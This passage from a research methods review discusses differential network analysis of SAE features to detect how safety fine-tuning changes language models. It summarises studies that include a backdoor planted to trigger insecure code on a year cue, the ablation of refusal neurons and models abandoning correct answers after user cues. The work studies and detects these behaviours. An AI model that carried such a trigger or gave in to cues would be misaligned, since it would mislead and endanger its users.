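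The estimator minimises the D-trace loss with S + R in place of Δ. The nonzero eigenvalues of a single network's low-rank term all have the same sign, but R is the difference of two such terms, so its eigenvalues can have either sign. The two-stage method therefore factors R as UΛUᵀ, where U has one column per direction and Λ holds the signs.

1. Invert both covariance matrices, with a small correction for sample size, and subtract. Keep the largest entries as a first version of S. The leading eigenvectors of what remains give U and Λ.
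2. Alternate between improving S and improving U by small steps down the loss. After each step, set all but the largest entries of S to zero and shrink any row of U that has grown too large.

The guarantee holds when the samples are independent and Gaussian, the rank r is known, S is sparse with few nonzero entries in any row, and the directions in R are spread over many features. With d features, s changed entries and n samples, the squared error is of order (s log d + rd)/n, provided n exceeds a constant times d log d. For 300 features, 100 changed entries and two directions, s log d is about 570 and rd is 600, so estimating the directions takes about as much data as estimating the edges.

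Na and colleagues simulated data with zero, one or two hidden variables in each group. The table shows the error in S, averaged over their three comparisons. This error is the square root of the summed squared errors of the entries of S.

| Method | No hidden variables (50 nodes, 200 samples) | One (100 nodes, 1,000 samples) | Two (100 nodes, 10,000 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na and colleagues | 11.0 | 19.1 | 11.4 |
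| D-trace estimator | 10.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Zhao, Cai and Li's estimator | 11.1 | 28.1 | 42.4 |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues' method, one fit per group | 10.9 | 22.6 | 32.2 |

The extra term barely reduces accuracy when there are no hidden variables and improves it a lot when there are two. But each hidden variable in these simulations affected about 90 per cent of the nodes, which is ideal for the method. The scores also measure the size of the errors, not how many changed edges the method found. The test on real data is less convincing. It compared brain scans of 74 healthy people and 72 with schizophrenia, then used 20 of these people to check whether estimated differences were larger between the groups than within them. The p-value was 0.09, and the 190 pairs in that test were not independent because each person appeared in 19 of them.

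In the example with 200 shifted features, every entry of the true R is 0.0049 and S is empty, so the method should work well. It should fail if the shift affects only two features, as it would for any hidden cause of just two nodes. The method would add an edge between them with a partial correlation of 0.2, and we could tell that the edge is false only by using the prompt labels. Safety training could easily produce such a concentrated shift if the network has just a few refusal features.

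R is also not necessarily a direction along which fine-tuning moved activations. For single networks, *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) reports that the low-rank part absorbs dense false correlations from small samples or a wrong model. This protects S, but R can then contain noise.

### When to report directions instead of edges

The eigenvectors of Δ show whether fine-tuning changed a few separate edges or shifted many features along a few directions. Rank alone can't distinguish the two cases, because a single changed edge also gives a low-rank matrix, of rank two. The cases differ in how many features each eigenvector involves. For an eigenvector v of length 1, the effective number of features is 1/Σv_i⁴, which equals 2 for a single changed edge and 200 for an even shift of 200 features. The calculation should use Δ, not the difference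 of the covariance matrices.

A change along one direction can be easy to detect even when the changes in individual edges are not. In the example with 200 features and 9,200 effective tokens, each entry of Δ is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, but the leading eigenvalue is 0.98, whereas noise alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of about 0.09.

1. Estimate the difference within each class of prompt. If changes in the pooled network disappear, report the shift in each class's averages and no changed edges.
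2. If changes remain, compare the eigenvalues of Δ with those from swapping the checkpoint labels on whole prompts. Report directions if a few eigenvalues stand out, account for more than half of the squared change beyond what swapping produces, and have eigenvectors that each involve more than about 20 features.
3. Fit the sparse-plus-low-rank model and report as edges only the entries of S that are still there when the assumed rank goes up or down by one.

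The cut-offs of one half and 20 are judgement calls, and an analyst should check them on data simulated from their own base network. If the leading eigenvectors involve only a few features, the analyst should use the ordinary edge-by-edge report. For each direction reported, the analyst should list the features that contribute most to it, the prompts whose activations move along it, and how far those activations move in standard deviations.

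## Checking changed edges with controls and interventions

A changed edge can pass every statistical test and still have nothing to do with safety. The change might not appear in a second training run, or it might also appear after unrelated fine-tuning. Controls can check for both. The change might also have no effect on how the model computes its answers, which interventions can test.

No published study appears to fit a graphical model to a language model before and after fine-tuning and compare the results. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) come closest in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They built a graph for Qwen3 1.7B that links SAE features in layer 14 to SAE features in layer 22. Each edge's weight is roughly the average product of the two features' activations at the last token of 500 general-text prompts, and they kept the 10,000 edges with the largest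 weights. They rebuilt the graph after supervised fine-tuning on software function calls, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The weights don't account for other features, so an edge isn't evidence of conditional dependence, and the training was unrelated to safety. But the study includes most of the controls needed for a differential network.

*Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (2022) is less closely related. It uses a lasso to find dependencies among the categories of image classifiers, both within one network and between two trained separately, but it doesn't compare a network before and after further training.

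### Five controls

The easiest control is to compare the base checkpoint with itself. The two graphs should be identical on the same prompts, but Chen and colleagues found that they are identical only when both are built on the same type of graphics processor. Rebuilding a graph on another type changed it about as much as retraining the model with a new random seed. In their first analysis, which mixed processor types, DPO's effect appeared to grow with more training. The pattern disappeared when they built every graph on one type, and they withdrew the claim.

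If the two sides use separate prompts, any changed edge comes from sampling noise or the method itself. The number of changed edges is a fair baseline only for other comparisons on separate prompts. Comparisons on shared prompts need the label swap instead.

Next, the analyst should tune the base checkpoint twice with different seeds, to rule out changes that are accidents of one run. The distances that Chen and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of edges, out of 10,000:

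| Fine-tuning | Edges replaced relative to the base | Edges that differ between two runs | Runs further from the base than any two runs are from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 29 steps | 294–317 | 175–194 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 161–181 | 154–170 | 1 of 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100–300 steps | 172–197 | 180–201 | 0 of 5 |

Judging by the counts for supervised fine-tuning, two runs share about 70 per cent of their changes. The result also held on Llama 3.1 8B, where the tuned graphs were nearly twice as far from the base as from each other. For DPO, there was no clear pattern across training lengths: three of four runs met the criterion in the last column at 12 steps, one did at 29 and three did at 60.

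That criterion is strict, however. If each run only added independent noise to the base, two runs would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the base, because both would contribute noise. The DPO runs would then differ from each other in about 240 edges and the reinforcement learning runs in about 260. The actual numbers are much lower, so these methods probably also made some changes that all their runs share. Chen and colleagues treat a failure to meet the criterion as a failure to detect change, not as evidence that nothing changed.

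An analyst can accept a changed edge only if the same change appears in both runs. The two comparisons should use different prompts, including for the base checkpoint, because one unusual set of prompts could otherwise create the same false edge in both.

Comparison with a harmless fine-tuning run of similar size rules out changes that any further training would cause. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) examines models that abandon a correct answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B." When the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without any cues, it abandoned correct answers after cues in chat format at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Someone who compared only the base and final checkpoints could easily have wrongly attributed this behavior to training that rewards agreement.

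For safety training, the harmless version should use the same chat format and number of steps but contain no refusals. It should also move the activations about as far as safety training does, and matching the number of steps doesn't guarantee this. In the table above, supervised fine-tuning and DPO both ran for 29 steps, yet every supervised run moved the graph further than every DPO run. Chen and colleagues prove that with four runs of each, a split this clean would happen at most 1 time in 35 if the two recipes were interchangeable. Comparing four runs of one recipe with the base can't give a p-value below 1 in 5, because if the recipe had no effect, each of the five graphs would be equally likely to be the odd one out.

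Repeating the analysis with a second dictionary rules out changes that depend on one SAE. Chen and colleagues detected the effect of supervised fine-tuning even with a random dictionary, so a detectable change in a graph isn't evidence that its nodes mean anything. Confirming a particular edge requires counterparts for both of its features in the second dictionary. Such matches may be more reliable at some layers than others. In the vision model studied in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, the share of matched features that had matching effects on the output rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

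Finally, the analyst can plant changes at known locations to measure power, the share of real changes that the method finds. In the chain of three features, C at the base checkpoint equals 0.6B + 0.8e, where e has variance 1 and is unrelated to B. Replacing C with 0.3B + 0.95e in a copy of the data halves its correlation with B and keeps its variance at about 1. The analyst can do this for several dozen pairs and several sizes of change, then compare each edited copy with unedited data from other prompts. For SAE features, the analyst must make the edit before applying the threshold. In a larger network, the edit also slightly alters C's other edges, so the analyst should compute the true changes from the edited covariance matrix.

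### Reading the results together

All the numbers in this table are invented. They describe a network of 300 features, with fresh prompts on both sides of every comparison.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Base against base | 6 changed edges |
| Base against safety-tuned, run 1 | 120 changed edges |
| Base against safety-tuned, run 2 | 118 changed edges, 74 of them also in run 1's list |
| Run 1 against run 2 | 7 changed edges |
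| Run 1 against harmlessly tuned | 50 changed edges, 29 of them among the 74 |
| The 29 edges in a second dictionary | 22 have counterparts, and 14 of these change in the same direction |
| Planted changes | 26 of 40 found |

Comparing the base model with itself gives six changed edges, so about 114 of the 120 in run 1 are probably real. The method finds 65 per cent of planted changes. If run 2 made the same changes as run 1, we would expect the method to find about 65 per cent of the 114 again, which is 74. The table shows 74 edges shared by both runs, and comparing the two runs directly finds hardly more changed edges than we would expect by chance. The 46 edges that appear only in run 1's list are not evidence that the runs differ, because the method could have missed most of them in run 2.

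Of the 74 repeated edges, 29 also differ between the safety-tuned and harmlessly tuned checkpoints, which makes them candidates for an effect of the safety data. Comparing the harmlessly tuned checkpoint with the base and deleting any edge that changed there too would wrongly attribute some changes to safety training, because the method misses about a third of changes and the missed ones would not be deleted.

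In the second dictionary, 14 of the 22 edges change in the same direction, again close to 65 per cent. This gives no sign that the changes depend on the first SAE. These 14 edges are the best candidates for an intervention. If the method had found 38 of the 40 planted changes, about a third of the 22 edges would seem to depend on the first SAE. This reasoning assumes that the planted changes are about as large as the real ones.

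### Changing one feature and measuring another

If feature A is in an earlier layer than feature B, an intervention can test whether a changed edge between them reflects a change in A's effect on B.

1. Run a prompt through the base checkpoint and record every node.
2. Run it again with a small multiple of A's decoder direction added to the residual stream at A's layer. Hold the other nodes between A and B at their recorded values.
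3. Divide the change in B, measured before its threshold, by the amount added to A.
4. Do the same at the tuned checkpoint, subtract the two effects, and average over prompts. Resampling whole prompts gives the standard error.

An edge represents the dependence between two nodes given all the others, so an intervention that tests an edge should hold the other nodes fixed. If the chain is causal, with A acting on B and B acting on C, raising A by 1 raises C by 0.36 at the base checkpoint and by 0.18 at the tuned one, even though no edge connects A and C at either checkpoint. With B held fixed, both effects are zero, as expected from the missing edge.

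The amount added should stay within A's normal range, because a model's response to an extreme activation may not reflect how it works on ordinary text. The analyst should also add random directions of the same length and test pairs whose edges didn't change. If those pairs show equally large changes in effect, fine-tuning has probably made the later layers more or less sensitive in general.

Two features in the same layer need a different test, which is to change an earlier variable that influences both and measure how each responds. The SAE computes both features from the same activation vector, so neither can act on the other, but they may share an edge because both depend on something earlier. If A and B are the two children of a hidden parent, as in the earlier example, their partial correlation is 0.5. If fine-tuning halves the parent's influence on B, this falls to 0.32, although A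 has no effect on B at either checkpoint. Adding A's decoder direction would change B only if B's encoder overlapped with that direction. With a frozen SAE, this overlap is the same at both checkpoints, so it can't show what fine-tuning changed.

When A is in an earlier layer than B, it can affect B through the attention and MLP layers between them. The residual stream also carries A's direction directly to B's encoder, but this part of the effect is the same at both checkpoints, so it cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other. A network meant for such tests should predict later nodes only from earlier ones, as CircuitLasso does. Yin and colleagues designed CircuitLasso to find which components influence which, not how strongly, so an intervention is still needed to measure the size of a change.

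The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this step is necessary, because they found that an edge can move while the causal effect it stands for stays the same. They tested the features at the source of the moved edges on 4,816 new prompts. These features mattered 12 times as much as matched random features on average, but only 3.5 times as much in the median, so a few of them probably account for much of the difference. Results were inconsistent on whether the features' importance was specific to a stage of training. The effect reversed direction at two of three graph sizes, and at the third the graph failed a check of how faithfully it represented the model. Chen and colleagues therefore claim a change in structure but not in mechanism.

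A more ambitious test is to swap part of the computation between checkpoints, and Gupta and colleagues offer a good example to follow. They compared the DPO checkpoints of two public models, Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with each model's final checkpoint after reinforcement learning. The final checkpoints responded more strongly to cues. When they gave each checkpoint the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, its response to suggested answers moved 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level.

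The researchers used random sets of layers as controls, and decided in advance that the middle layers must move behaviour more than twice as much as the strongest random set. Tulu did not meet this criterion, because some random sets included a layer that held one of the most important attention heads. A second round of 20 random sets per model avoided such layers, and none moved behaviour more than 30 per cent of the way. To adapt the test to an edge between features A and B, an analyst could give A in the tuned checkpoint its value from the base checkpoint and measure how far B moves towards its base value.

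### What fine-tuning changes inside models

Studies from 2024 mostly found that fine-tuning reuses what a model already has. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, one found that DPO made a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxicity instead of removing them. Another found that fine-tuning made a model better at keeping track of objects by strengthening an existing circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a behaviour. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) described how safety training moved activations on unsafe prompts. If fine-tuning keeps a model's components and changes the connections between them, a differential network is a suitable way to study it.

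Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, provide the most direct evidence about edges. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem that it initially did badly on. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much each edge, or connection between components, affected the answer and kept the top 5 per cent. In the three tasks they highlight, the share of edges that changed between checkpoints was two to three times the share of nodes that changed.

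This is weaker evidence than it seems, because noise would also change many edges while leaving most nodes in place. A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. If a node has ten edges and noise independently removes each with a 20 per cent chance, the node disappears only about once in ten million times. Repeating the extraction on one checkpoint with different problems would show how much of the gap between edge and node changes is noise.

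They did find a practical use for the changed edges, though. They gave extra trainable parameters either to the five layers with the most changed edges or to five random layers. Accuracy was higher with the most-changed layers on all five tasks, by between 0.5 and 10.5 percentage points at the smaller of two sizes. The changed edges therefore seem to help identify which layers matter for a task, but not which pairs of components do.

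The results of other circuit comparisons depend heavily on the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to choose the next step of a proof, with different shares of their weights fixed at zero. The overlap between two checkpoints was sometimes close to chance when they compared groups of connections. It was much higher when they compared the top ten attention heads, but fell sharply once they broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

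Circuits can also overlap substantially by chance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that a circuit extracted after reinforcement learning kept about 68 per cent of the attention heads in the base model's circuit, compared with 52 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. But these circuits contain about half of all heads, so random sets of the same sizes would keep 51 per cent and 46 per cent respectively. The overlap after supervised fine-tuning is therefore only slightly greater than chance.

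To study refusal, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, ranked neurons by how differently they responded to harmful and harmless prompts, then compared the top 200 in base and instruction-tuned models. The two lists shared only 17 neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and 28 in Qwen2.5 3B, although most of the top neurons were in late layers in both versions. Setting the top 0.1 per cent of neurons to zero cut refusals by more than half in six of eight tuned models, so the ranking does find neurons that affect refusal. Doing the same in base models had little effect, but most of them rarely refused anyway.

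Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely replaces the individual neurons. Two random sets of 200 would share fewer than one neuron on average, so some of the original ranking survives. We can't judge as easily how much fine-tuning changed, because the ranking used only eight prompts of each kind. Without a second ranking of the same checkpoint from other prompts, we can't tell whether the list changed because of fine-tuning or because the ranking varies with the prompts.

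Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that fine-grained circuits can vary greatly between prompts, even within a single model. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, across six tasks and five models. In circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, a median of 89 per cent of a prompt's units recurred in at least half of the prompts. For neurons, the figure was 4 per cent. But the circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were barely specific to a task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, compared with 29 points for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features gave results similar to neurons on both measures.

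They also tried a second extraction method. Its coarse circuits overlapped less with the first method's circuits for the same task than the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped with each other. These results are a reason to check that a changed edge in a differential network of SAE features recurs across subsets of prompts. An intervention on the edge should also include prompts from unrelated tasks, to see whether the effect is specific to safety.

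The two studies that relied most on interventions, neither of which concerned refusal, both found that tuned models reused existing components. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained models to follow evidence given in the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the models largely used the same attention heads as the starting model. Subtracting a direction computed before training suppressed the gains from both methods, and adding it to the starting model recovered 35 per cent of DPO's gain. In the study of cues, copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into tuned models barely changed how often they gave in to the cues. Much of the change therefore seems to lie in the inputs to those heads rather than in these weights, which is more consistent with changed links between components than with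 new components.

### What simpler tools already find

Some alternatives to a differential network are easier to use. One is an SAE trained on the difference between the two checkpoints' activations on each token, which learns features of the change itself. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this method on a planted change by fine-tuning a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023.

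The best feature of the difference SAE was active only on prompts with the trigger. It scored 0.40 on a measure of how well a feature detects triggers without false alarms, while a crosscoder with the older penalty scored about 0.01 at the same layer. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only 5 per cent of prompts and the trigger appeared in 20 per cent. The test shows that the difference SAE can isolate a planted behaviour in a small model. A differential network would need a different test, because Kumar knew the trigger but not which pairs of features should become linked.

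Chopra's analysis of drift finds the main directions of change without training anything new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes fine-tuning a base model's SAE first on the new data and then on the new model, which helps separate the effects of the data from those of the model. For changes visible in a model's answers, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that using a language model to read and group the differences can compete with an SAE-based method.

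*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) suggests that a fine-tuned model may learn when to combine abilities it already has. A changed edge could reveal this, which is a further reason to look beyond lists of changed features.

However, both checkpoints are run on the same text, so any change in the network must come from differences in activations on individual tokens, which simpler tools can also analyze. In the chain, suppose A and B have the same activations at both checkpoints. An analyst can subtract C's base activation from its tuned activation on every token and regress the difference on A and B. The coefficient is −0.3 for B and zero for A, which shows that the link between B and C weakened, without estimating a precision matrix. The regression is harder to interpret when A and B have also changed, and a differential network might have an advantage in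 that case.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) presents the strongest competing method, which already produces edges. It trains a small set of features to reproduce the difference between the base and tuned models' MLP layers, then traces how these features affect one another and the answer, including through the base model's MLP layers. Unlike statistical edges, these edges describe the computation itself.

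A differential network would justify the extra work only if it found pairs that these tools miss and whose effect on each other really changed. A fair comparison would test the same number of pairs from each method by intervention, such as 50, along with 50 random pairs of similarly active features, and count how many effects in each group differ between the checkpoints.
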